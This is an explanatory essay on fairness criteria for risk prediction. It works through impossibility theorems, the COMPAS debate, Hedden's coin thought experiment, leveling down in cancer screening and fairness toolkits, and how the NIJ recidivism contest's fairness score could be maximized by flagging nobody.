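Courts often see the score itself, and one might hope that a score could be fair in both senses even if a yes-or-no flag can't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it generally can't either. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: a score of 60 percent means a 60 percent risk in every group.
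- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in every group.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in every group.

The two balance conditions are equalized odds restated for scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. This limit applies however the score is produced, including by a panel of human experts.

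A short proof appears in Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017). Let $F$ be the average score of people without the outcome, and let $M$ be how far the average score of people with the outcome falls short of 1. Both are zero for a perfect score. If a score is calibrated, its average over the whole group equals the base rate:

$$p\,(1-M) + (1-p)\,F = p \quad\text{so}\quad M = \frac{1-p}{p}\,F$$

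$M$ equals $F$ in a group with a base rate of 50 percent and is four times $F$ in a group with a base rate of 20 percent. The two groups can have the same $F$ and the same $M$ only if $F$ and $M$ are both zero, which means perfect prediction.

If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but the scores are useless because they are all the same. More informative scores may also meet the conditions, but equal base rates don't guarantee that they will.

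Pleiss and colleagues then asked what happens if a developer keeps calibration and equalizes only one kind of error, such as $M$. They assumed that the developer can't improve the score for the group with the larger error, and so has to make the other group's score worse. They proved that no method does this with less error than a crude one, which replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group with the group average.

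Suppose calibrated scores give group A an $F$ and an $M$ of 0.3 each, and give group B an $F$ of 0.1 and an $M$ of 0.4. To equalize $M$, the developer has to replace the scores of a randomly chosen half of group A with a flat 50 percent. This raises group A's $M$ to 0.4 without making anyone in group B better off, which is leveling down. It also raises group A's $F$ to 0.4, so the gap in $F$ between the groups grows from 0.2 to 0.3.

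Calibrated scores can't equalize $F$ in this example. Group B's $F$ would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.3, but giving everyone in group B the base rate of 20 percent, the least informative calibrated score, raises it only to 0.2. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS. Even if a court gave every white defendant the base rate for white defendants, the average score among those who don't reoffend would still be lower than the average among Black defendants who don't reoffend.

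Their results on the other two datasets were less extreme. When they predicted income, they could equalize $M$ between women and men, but the gap in $F$ grew. When they predicted heart disease, they could equalize a weighted sum of the two errors between middle-aged and older adults with almost no added error, because the sums were already nearly equal. For criminal justice, they concluded that the most useful change would be a more accurate score for Black defendants, built from more data or more informative features. Hardt and colleagues had made a similar point about credit.

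### How risk is distributed within a group

Critics of equalized odds also point out that a group's error rates depend on both the threshold and how risk is spread among its members. This objection does not depend on base rates.

Suppose a court detains everyone with at least a 30 percent risk of committing a violent crime, and that its risk estimates are as good as possible. Two groups of 1,000 defendants both have a base rate of 20 percent. In the first, everyone has a 20 percent risk, so the court detains nobody and the false positive rate is zero. In the second, 500 people have a 5 percent risk and 500 have a 35 percent risk. The court detains the riskier half, which includes 325 of the 800 people in the group who would have committed no violent crime. The false positive rate is therefore 41 percent, even though the court applied the same standard to both groups.

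Economists who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. A court's standard shows in how it treats marginal people, those right at the threshold. A false positive rate also depends on people far above the threshold, so it can differ between groups even when the court applies the same standard to each.

The same effect explains another of ProPublica's complaints, that COMPAS overstated risk for Black defendants and understated it for white defendants. Among Black defendants, COMPAS flagged 59 percent, while 51 percent had a new arrest. Among white defendants, it flagged 35 percent, while 39 percent had a new arrest. Accurate scores can produce this pattern. If everyone in a group had a 60 percent risk, a threshold of 50 percent would flag all of them, though only about 60 percent would be arrested again.

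Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out a weakness in their own argument. The first group in the example might look uniform only because the court lacks, or ignores, information that tells its members apart. An official who wanted to keep white defendants out of jail could give each of them the white average score, which is below the threshold, while scoring Black defendants individually. The scores would be calibrated and the threshold would be the same for everyone. They compare this to redlining, in which lenders judged applicants by their neighborhood to turn away creditworthy minorities. They knew of no evidence that anyone had deliberately done this with risk scores, but carelessness could have a similar effect.

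So a single threshold doesn't prove that a system is fair, and a large gap in error rates is still a good reason to look at what information goes into the scores. (Whether unequal error rates are wrong in themselves is a separate philosophical question.)

### What equal false positive rates would cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated how much closing the gap would increase violent crime. They assumed that a court wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible for a given number of detentions. Under that assumption, they proved that the best rule is a single risk threshold for everyone, and that the best rule with equal false positive rates generally needs a different threshold for each race.

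They used ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants and trained their own model, without race as an input, to predict whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. The model was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. They then compared rules that each detain 30 percent of defendants.

Under a single threshold, the court would detain 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants among those who would commit no violent crime. Equalizing these rates would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7 percent, and 14 percent of the people in jail would be "low risk", meaning that the court would have released them under the single threshold. Requiring the court to detain the same share of each race would increase violent crime by 9 percent, and 17 percent of detainees would be low risk.

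If a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, equalizing false positive rates means releasing about 42 of those 300 and detaining 42 less risky people instead. The court does this by raising the risk threshold for detaining Black defendants and lowering it for white defendants. This benefits Black defendants, the worst-off group by false positive rate, so it is not pure leveling down, but some white defendants go to jail who would otherwise have gone home. A white defendant could also go to jail while an equally risky Black defendant goes free, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues think US courts would probably subject such a rule to their strictest constitutional review.

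The estimate assumes that all violent crimes are equally harmful and all detentions equally damaging, though detaining someone who is raising children alone does more damage than detaining someone who isn't. It leaves out long-term effects and keeps the number of detentions fixed, so nobody can be released unless someone else is detained. It also covers only equal false positive rates. Full equalized odds would add a second requirement, which under the same assumptions could raise the estimate but not lower it.

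### Coming close on every measure

The impossibility results are about exact equality, and few people would object to a difference of two or three percentage points. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found many combinations in which false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs are all nearly equal, even when base rates differ moderately. Its experiments on five real datasets produced models that achieve this. Such models were often easier to find when the decision maker could flag only a small number of people, as with a limited number of loans or job interviews.

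This is consistent with the approximate version of their theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues also proved. Under that version, a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal, but "close" doesn't have to mean very close. In the opening example, if group B's base rate were 40 percent instead of 20, the same classifier would have PPVs of 88.9 and 84.2 percent and would pass all three tests with a tolerance of 5 points.

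COMPAS's base rates are only 12 points apart, about as close as in that example, but its predictions are so much less accurate that equal error rates would still leave PPVs of roughly 67 and 56 percent. Bell and colleagues also require equal PPVs only at the threshold in use, which is a weaker condition than calibration at every score. Their result helps when a classifier is accurate and base rates differ moderately, but a court with a less accurate score still has to choose between equal error rates and equal PPVs.

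### Whether the cost is overstated

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) challenges the cost estimates more directly. It argues that the usual estimates count mistakes against arrest records, which are the wrong standard because courts care about crime.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first tested whether race affects COMPAS scores. They used 60,789 COMPAS records and three statistical methods that compare Black people with otherwise similar people of other races, and concluded that being Black raises a person's score by 12 to 19 percent. This would be strong evidence of bias if the people compared were alike in the relevant ways. They write that they controlled for criminal history, but the variables they list, such as sex, year of birth, marital status and custody status, include no count of earlier arrests or convictions. Criminal history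 is one of the main inputs to COMPAS, so differences in it may explain part of the gap in scores.

They also trained an ordinary model on the COMPAS scores. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. Models that turn probabilities into yes-or-no answers often exaggerate differences this way, which is a reason to use them cautiously.

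In the second part, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested what fairness constraints do. They used the Fairlearn library to train models with and without a constraint, and checked the predictions against new arrests in a corrected version of ProPublica's data. The figures below show the results with equalized odds as the constraint. The article counts a low-risk prediction as a "positive", so the figures are converted to the usual convention, in which a positive, or flag, means high risk.

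| | No constraint | Equalized odds constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Black people with no new arrest: flagged | 96 of 359 (27%) | 27 of 359 (8%) |
| Others with no new arrest: flagged | 45 of 444 (10%) | 12 of 444 (3%) |
| Black people with a new arrest: flagged | 200 of 262 (76%) | 129 of 262 (49%) |
| Others with a new arrest: flagged | 90 of 179 (50%) | 51 of 179 (28%) |

By these counts, overall accuracy hardly changed. The first model predicted correctly for 952 of 1,244 people and the second for 944, which supports the claim that fairness need not make predictions much less accurate. A separate accuracy table in the article shows a larger fall for Black people, from 73.8 to 69.2 percent, and a small rise for others.

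But the second model differs from the first in more than fairness. It flagged 219 people instead of 431, and raising the threshold would also reduce the number flagged. It wrongly flagged 102 fewer people but missed 110 more who went on to have a new arrest. It also didn't satisfy equalized odds, since the true positive rates were still 21 points apart.

In the main analysis, the model constrained to satisfy demographic parity flagged only 23 of 1,244 people. It also came very close to satisfying equalized odds, because a model that flags almost nobody has true and false positive rates near zero in every group.

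These results can't be compared directly with the 7 percent estimate, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detentions fixed, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai let the number of flags fall by half. A fair test would compare the constrained model with an unconstrained one that also flagged 219 people, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai did not report that comparison.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's central argument doesn't depend on that comparison. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, some of the "missed" reoffenders did nothing that a white person would have been arrested for, and releasing them poses little risk to the public. They conclude that a constraint doesn't reduce public safety as long as it corrects for no more than the bias in the arrest data, but they accept that it could correct for more than that.

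Nobody knows which of these is true, because their data omit crimes that didn't lead to an arrest. The argument is strongest for minor offenses such as drug possession, which their outcome measure includes. It is weaker against the 7 percent estimate, which counts only arrests for violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research finding that the racial makeup of people arrested for violence matches what victims report. The argument also doesn't explain why the constrained model missed 39 additional people in the table who were not Black.

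Accounting for bias in arrest data would not remove the original conflict either. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examined how the COMPAS figures would change if some white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Enough undetected reoffending could make any one measure equal for the two groups, but each measure required a different amount.

Both teams' results allow for a remedy that helps one group without harming the other. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that a court could raise the threshold for everyone, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them, so that a mistaken flag does less harm. The constrained model in the table did something like raising the threshold. Wrongful flags fell by about 70 percent both among Black people and among everyone else. The harm falls instead on the victims of any crimes that the 110 additional people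 commit after release.

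## A thought experiment with coins: are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

The COMPAS dispute left open whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves or only a sign that something else may be wrong. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued that they are at most a sign. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he described a predictor that seems perfectly fair but has unequal error rates.

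### Two rooms of coins

A lottery gives everyone in a population a biased coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A second lottery sends each person to room A or room B. Everyone will toss their coin once, and the task is to predict who will get heads (the "heads people"). The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.25. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

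| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads people, predicted heads | 9 | 6 |
| Heads people, predicted tails | 2 | 4 |
| Tails people, predicted heads | 3 | 4 |
| Tails people, predicted tails | 6 | 6 |
| True positive rate | 9/11 (82%) | 6/10 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 3/9 (33%) | 4/10 (40%) |

The predictor violates equalized odds, and room B has the worse rate on both measures. Yet nobody in room B seems to have grounds for complaint. The predictor ignores which room people are in, so a coin labeled 0.6 gets the same prediction in either room. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are labeled closer to 0.5, which makes their flips harder to predict. This is the infra-marginality problem from the recidivism debate.

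The base rates in this version differ slightly, at 55 and 50 percent, but that difference doesn't cause the unequal error rates. In Hedden's own version, the 8 coins in room A are labeled 0.125 instead of 0.25, so each room has 10 people whose coins land heads. The true positive rates still differ, at 90 percent in room A and 60 percent in room B, and so do the false positive rates, at 30 and 40 percent.

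Enforcing equalized odds would only make the predictions worse. The labels contain everything anyone could know in advance, so nobody can do better in room B. The predictor would therefore have to do worse in room A, for instance by ignoring some labels and guessing. With the coins in the table, it could be right about at most 12 of the 20 people in room A on average, instead of 15.

### The argument and its premises

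The argument has three premises:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, every fair predictor satisfies it.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair.
3. The coin predictor has unequal true positive rates and unequal false positive rates.

It follows that neither kind of equality is necessary for fairness, so equalized odds isn't necessary either. The first premise is just the definition of "necessary", and the third is arithmetic, so the dispute is about the second.

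Hedden uses "unfairness" to mean treating someone worse because of the group they belong to. The coin predictor doesn't do this. It uses only the coin's bias, which is clearly relevant, and the lotteries ensure that the bias isn't a stand-in for the room. No other predictor could be expected to do as well.

One might object that a prediction can't be unfair, or fair in any interesting sense, if nothing depends on it. Hedden replies that one could attach rewards and penalties to the predictions, and people would still not be treated differently because of their room.

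He checked 11 statistical criteria, and his version of the example violates 10 of them, including equal positive predictive value, which Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS. A prediction of heads is right 75 percent of the time in room A and 60 percent in room B. So the example counts against Northpointe's measure as well as ProPublica's.

The only criterion left is calibration within groups. The coin example shows only that calibration might be necessary for fairness. Hedden's separate argument for it is that if the same score meant different risks in different groups, using it would amount to treating people differently because of their group. He doesn't think calibration is enough to make a predictor fair.

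### Would anyone prefer to be in the other group?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reached a similar conclusion about false positive rates with a different argument. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are wrong.

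A grade of B is therefore correct 80 percent of the time in both sections. But the false positive rate, which here is the share of A papers that got a B, is 2/20 (10 percent) in section 1 and 4/10 (40 percent) in section 2. Filbert, a student in section 2 whose A paper got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1.

Long thinks that Filbert can complain about his grade but not about his section. His argument runs as follows:

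1. A higher false positive rate in his own section gives Filbert no reason to wish he had been in the other one.
2. If a difference between groups gives people no reason to prefer the other group, it gives them no complaint of unfair procedure.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the difference isn't enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

To support the first step, Long supposes that the teacher grades section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs there, of which 3 are wrong. The false positive rate in section 1 is now 15 percent, still well below 40 percent. But Filbert should prefer section 2, because the teacher is less harsh there.

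The first step works only if the teacher would have given Filbert's paper the same grade in either section. Long assumes this, but it doesn't follow from his numbers. In both sections, the teacher gives a B to 80 percent of the papers that deserve one, but gives a B to a much larger share of the A papers in section 2 than in section 1. Perhaps the A papers in section 2 were harder to tell from B papers. Or perhaps the teacher expected weaker work from section 2 and gave Bs more readily there. If so, Filbert might have got his A in section 1, and he has a legitimate complaint even though a B is equally reliable in both sections. The gap in false positive rates would be a good reason to check whether this happened.

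Long's other main argument is that equalizing false positive rates sometimes requires clearly unfair treatment. Suppose a program gives cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County had the higher base rate, so equalizing false positive rates would mean setting a higher threshold for them. Some would then be denied money that white defendants with the same risk received. When being labeled high-risk leads to jail instead, the same higher threshold favors Black defendants. Long concludes that the criterion led to a plausible recommendation in the COMPAS case for the wrong reason, because the group with more false positives also happened to be the disadvantaged one.

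He thinks equal false positive rates seem fair because they resemble a fair lottery. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 of them have to stay behind. Everyone should have the same 20 percent chance of missing out, so the rate should be the same for men and women. But a predictor has only estimates of who is short enough, and it can equalize the rates only by treating men and women with the same estimate differently.

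In Long's view, thresholds should instead depend on how bad each kind of error is. If correct decisions do no harm, and $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$ are the harms of a needless detention and a mistaken release, a court that wants to minimize expected harm should detain people whose risk is above

$$\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a needless detention is three times as bad as a mistaken release, the threshold for detention is 75 percent. Long sees many reasons to believe that pretrial detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities. If a needless detention were four times as bad as a mistaken release for them, their threshold would be 80 percent. So he accepts group-specific thresholds because the harm is unequal, but these thresholds needn't make the error rates equal.

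He also allows that error rates can affect the harm, since each further detention may do more damage when a large share of a community's harmless people are already in jail.

### Error rates as evidence

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) gives error rates a larger role. She starts from the difference between what to believe and what to do. In one of her examples, a bat has been in a baby's house, and a pediatrician recommends rabies shots even though the baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, because untreated rabies is fatal. Equal predictive value helps a judge know what to believe about a defendant. Fairness is mostly about how the judge then acts, which also depends on how the judge weighs the two kinds of error.

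Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. For COMPAS, this ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. COMPAS tended to err by rating Black defendants as dangerous and white defendants as safe. If juries could convict Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, but needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants, people would call it discrimination. Hellman worries that unequal error ratios could reflect a similar double standard.

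Her measure is weaker than equalized odds. If the false positive and false negative rates are 10 and 20 percent in one group and 20 and 40 percent in another, the ratios are equal but the error rates aren't.

Hellman accepts that infra-marginality can make the ratios differ even when a court applies one standard to everyone. She therefore writes that a gap between the ratios is "not constitutive of unfairness", but gives two reasons for caution.

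The data may be wrong, as arrest records can be, or they may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. Suppose leaving school early predicts reoffending, and Black defendants left early more often because their schools were worse. An algorithm that uses schooling then treats them worse because of that earlier injustice. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

Neither worry applies to the coins, which are correctly labeled and were handed out by lottery. Both worries are realistic in court, so the coin example can't show that courts can safely ignore a gap in error rates. Hedden agrees that a gap may be some evidence of unfairness.

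*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that Hellman's idea of compounding injustice applies too broadly. It compares a predictive system with one that processes camera footage. Both have unequal error rates across racial groups, and the objection about compounding injustice applies to both, but they seem morally different. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use error rates or past injustice to decide which systems are unfair. It is less of a problem for Hellman's more modest proposal to look more closely at any system with unequal error rates.

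Hellman suggests reducing the harm that a flag does and making predictions more accurate. An algorithm could use race to decide which other facts to consider, for instance by counting unstable housing only for white defendants if it predicts reoffending only for them. She argues that the law is more open to this than most developers assume. She doesn't recommend closing the gap in error rates with a different cut-off for each race, which she thinks US constitutional law doesn't allow.

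### People are not coins

A more direct reply to Hedden is that his example leaves out what makes most predictions about people troubling. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, point out that each coin's label describes that coin alone. One can find a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times. A court can't repeatedly release the same defendant to measure their risk, so COMPAS estimates it from what other, similar people did.

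Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally. They compare two car insurers. One bases a driver's premium on that driver's own record, and the other also uses the records of people of the same age and sex. The second insurer makes the driver pay for how other people drive. Many philosophers think people have a right to be treated as individuals, though other considerations can override it.

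If so, predictions based on other people need a justification, such as a large benefit to the public. Viganò and colleagues suggest that the justification might succeed only if the harm from mistakes is spread proportionately across groups, and that "proportionately" could mean satisfying equalized odds. They conclude only that Hedden's coin example doesn't rule this out.

The right to be treated as an individual is itself disputed, partly because even a driver's own record predicts the future only with the help of generalizations. A bigger problem is that the reply doesn't address another version of Hedden's argument, which doesn't use coins. This version involves real people, a real outcome such as reoffending, and any well-calibrated predictor, including one trained on other people's records. The people are assigned to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms,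 but nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room, even if past injustice affected their scores.

This version shows that basing predictions on other people isn't enough to make equal error rates necessary. But Hedden acknowledges that his rooms, unlike races, are not the basis of historical oppression and don't affect how people behave or what features they have. So someone could hold that error rates must be equal between races, though not between random rooms. Neither version refutes this narrower requirement, but its supporters still have to explain why a history of oppression calls for equal error rates rather than some other remedy.

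### Fair predictions and fair decisions

Perhaps the requirement applies to decisions and not to predictions. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues that it is a mistake to search for a single criterion of fairness, because most systems work in two stages that raise separate questions of fairness. The system first predicts something about a person, and then someone uses the prediction to allocate a benefit or burden. Hedden's argument is mainly about the prediction stage.

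For the allocation stage, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that can support equal error rates. Under it, people who are equal in the features that justify different outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of morally arbitrary traits such as race.

What the principle requires depends on which features justify the outcome. If people are entitled to a loan because they would in fact repay it, the principle supports equal opportunity, or equalized odds if it also covers defaulters. But if a low estimated risk justifies a loan, people with the same risk should be treated alike, as they are under a single threshold.

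The coin example can't decide between these views, because landing heads doesn't entitle anyone to anything. Suppose everyone the predictor calls heads gets a prize. Heads people in room B are then less likely to win than heads people in room A, but they did nothing to earn the prize. A defendant who won't commit a crime has a much stronger claim not to be in jail, and that claim seems to depend on what they will do, not on their score. This is probably the best reason to care about equal error rates in court. Long replies that a judge doesn't know which defendants are harmless and can act only on the risk. That is a good answer about where to set the threshold, but it doesn't excuse a court that could learn more about defendants and doesn't try.

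Hedden also separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of its effects. He gives the example of a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A city could exempt them, but it could also keep the charge and cut their income tax, which would reduce both traffic and inequality. Likewise, a government could leave a fair predictor alone and change the bail rules or address the causes of crime. He accepts that such reforms may be politically impossible, and that a government can then have good reason to modify a predictor even though it is fair.

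### What is left of the requirement

Some recent replies criticize calibration, the only criterion that the coin thought experiment didn't rule out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Hu argued in 2025 that calibration doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for Black and white people may not be calibrated for other groups they belong to. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated for every group.

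*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* makes a different argument against calibration. In ordinary hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration is enough to show unfair bias, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. The chapter concludes that one should be open, in principle, to correcting unequal false positive rates even if this disrupts calibration. These arguments remove one objection to enforcing equalized odds, but don't give a reason to enforce it.

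The coin example is a counterexample to the claim that every fair predictor must satisfy equalized odds. Defending that claim would require arguing that the predictor wrongs the people in room B, and none of these critics says so. Equalized odds might still be required for decisions about oppressed groups, but that is unproven.

Unequal error rates can still serve as a warning sign. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* argues that we should treat all fairness criteria like equalized odds this way. How much a gap in error rates proves depends on what else people know about the system and its setting. Everyone knows where the coins' scores came from, so the gap there proves nothing. A gap in COMPAS's error rates deserves investigation because the code is secret and the arrest data may be biased. In a 2025 article that the encyclopedia describes, Babic and Johnson King similarly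 argue that fairness means caring equally about each group, and they treat different ratios of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal concern.

Fleisher also notes that auditors and developers use the criteria differently. An auditor who calls a system unfair because its error rates differ treats equal error rates as necessary for fairness, which is the claim Hedden attacks. A developer who trains a model to have equal error rates, and then considers it fair, treats them as sufficient. This second claim is no more plausible, since a classifier that flags everybody also has equal error rates.

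In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone offer an alternative to equality. According to the encyclopedia, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved for that group without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged ones. The coin predictor passes this test even if the people in room B are disadvantaged, because nothing could make its predictions for them more accurate. A hospital or a court can seldom be so sure that its model can't be improved for the group it serves worst.

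## Cancer screening: helping the worst-off group and harming the others

A hospital whose model misses more cancers in one group can help that group even if it can't improve the model. It can lower that group's threshold for a follow-up scan, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) accept this change but object that fairness methods often also reduce the number of cancers found in the other group.

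### Two steps in an imaginary screening program

Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and has a lower true positive rate for Black patients than for white patients. The gap could have many causes, such as training data mostly from white patients. Since a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan, the hospital changes the ratings of the Black patients whom the system rated "low risk" with the least confidence to "high risk". It continues until it decides that finding more cancers would not be worth the extra false alarms. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that this decision is a judgment, with no objective tipping point.

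The system may still miss more cancers in Black patients after this. The hospital could then change some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk" until the miss rates match. Some of those patients would have cancer and lose their follow-up, and no Black patient would be better off.

To compare the two steps, suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, including 100 with cancer, and the hospital starts with one threshold for everyone.

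| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, original threshold | 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| Group B, original threshold | 70% | 10% | 70 | 90 |
| Group B, lower threshold | 80% | 25% | 80 | 225 |
| Group A, lower threshold | 95% | 20% | 95 | 180 |
| Group A, matched to B's true positive rate | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 |
| Group A, matched to both of B's rates | 80% | 25% | 80 | 225 |

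Lowering the threshold for group B finds 10 more cancers and causes 135 more false alarms, or 13.5 for each cancer. If the hospital lowers it for everyone, it also finds 5 more cancers in group A and causes 90 more false alarms there, or 18 for each cancer. So someone who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 15 false alarms should lower the threshold for group B only. Someone who thinks it is as bad as 20 should lower it for both groups, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 10 should lower it for neither. None of these choices reduces the number of cancers found in group A.

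None of them satisfies equalized odds either. With group B at the lower threshold, equalized odds requires group A to have a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 25 percent. The model is too accurate on group A to produce those rates with a single threshold. Starting from its original decisions, the hospital would have to randomly clear 13.1 percent of the people it flagged in group A and randomly flag 18.1 percent of those in the group it didn't. Group A would have 10 fewer diagnoses and 135 more false alarms, and group B would gain nothing.

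Equal opportunity does less harm. The hospital can match the true positive rates by giving group A a stricter threshold, which misses the same 10 cancers but spares 45 healthy people a false alarm. This is still a mistake by the hospital's own standard, because it accepted 13.5 false alarms to find one more cancer in group B but now misses one more cancer in group A for every 4.5 false alarms it avoids.

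Raising group B's detection rate to group A's original 90 percent would avoid the lost diagnoses. The hospital could do this by flagging a random half of the people in group B it still does not flag, but that would raise the group's false positive rate to 62.5 percent. A still lower threshold might do somewhat better. Equalized odds would require the same false positive rate in group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues list reducing both kinds of error at once as the direct remedy under equalized odds, but add that this "may not be possible".

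### Why the second step happens

Hardly anyone would take the second step on purpose. It happens because equal opportunity requires groups to have the same true positive rate but doesn't specify how high that rate should be. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement, and Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute leveling down to this combination of requiring equal rates and maximizing accuracy.

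The most accurate classifier leaves a person with a 45 percent risk unflagged. That prediction has a 55 percent chance of being right, so flagging the person loses 0.1 correct predictions on average. Flagging someone with a 20 percent risk loses 0.6. Closing the whole gap by flagging more people in the disadvantaged group soon means flagging people with low risks, which loses more accuracy per person. Less accuracy is lost by flagging only the near-even cases in that group, and no longer flagging people with a risk of about 55 percent in the other group, until the two groups' rates meet in between. Corbett-Davies and colleagues formalize this argument by proving that equal error rates require a different threshold for each race.

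The argument depends on the original thresholds being the most accurate ones. In screening they usually aren't, because hospitals deliberately set low thresholds, and this makes accuracy an even worse guide. The original system in the table classifies 1,780 of 2,000 people correctly. A system that flagged nobody would classify 1,800 correctly and satisfy equalized odds exactly.

### What the fairness toolkits do

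Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular toolkits to check whether ordinary software behaves this way. With Fairlearn, they trained decision trees on the Adult dataset, which uses census data to predict who has a high income. They let the trees grow deeper than the guide suggests, so that the models could treat women and men differently, and then enforced one criterion at a time: demographic parity, equal true positive rates, and equal true negative rates (specificity). Each criterion closed the gap by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Men's rates fell under the first two criteria and women's under the third.

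A method in IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit that reweights the training data produced the same pattern. Some of the toolkit's other code samples did not improve fairness even on their own training data.

In these runs, standard tools lowered the advantaged group's rate, but the disadvantaged group gained every time. A later experiment in the same article shows that the gain did not require the loss, at least for demographic parity. Mittelstadt and colleagues raised the share of women whom the model selected to the level that standard demographic parity had given them, and left the share of men unchanged.

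Readers of a typical fairness paper would not notice such a loss. Most papers report overall accuracy and the size of the gap between groups, and readers can't tell from either figure who gained and who lost.

Fairness methods sometimes help no group. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested such methods on neural networks that classify images, including photographs of celebrities' faces. The methods shrank the gap between groups by making the networks less accurate for every group, and most of all for the best-served one.

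Zietlow and colleagues' explanation is that a large network can label nearly all its training images correctly. Its error rates on those images are then close to zero in every group, so a constraint that compares them has nothing left to correct. The gap between groups appears on new images and depends on how well the network generalizes. A method that uses only the training images can't target this gap, but it can shrink it by accident, because almost anything that worsens the network's performance brings the groups' error rates closer together. They suspect that some methods do this by adding noise to training.

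They recommend judging such methods by the accuracy for the worst-served group. That group's true positive rate would be easier to inflate, since a classifier that flags everybody gets a perfect score. They also tried generating extra training images for whichever group did worst on images the network had not seen. This was the only method they tested that made the networks more accurate for the disadvantaged groups.

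### A contest that rewarded flagging nobody

The US National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the Justice Department, gave a public demonstration of the same weakness in 2021. It held a contest to forecast which people on parole in Georgia would be arrested again within one, two or three years. Entrants submitted a probability for each person. Some prizes depended only on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for a new arrest, 0 for none). The fairness prizes went to the entries with the highest value of

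$$(1-\text{Brier score})\,\bigl(1-|\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{Black}}-\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{white}}|\bigr)$$

where a probability of 0.5 or more counted as a flag. White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, explain that the institute chose false positives because people wrongly labeled high-risk may face excessive supervision, which earlier research had linked to bad outcomes.

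*A note on the multiplicative fairness score* (Mohler and Porter, 2021) compared several ways of maximizing this score for the first year. An ordinary linear regression wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of Black parolees and 3.0 percent of white parolees who were not arrested, and scored 0.793. A correction that lowered only the highest forecasts for Black parolees scored 0.804. Cutting every forecast above the threshold to 0.4999 scored 0.808, even though the resulting model predicted that nobody would reoffend.

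The trick works because the two halves of the formula use the forecasts differently. Changing a forecast from 0.6 to 0.4999 barely affects the Brier score, but it removes a flag.

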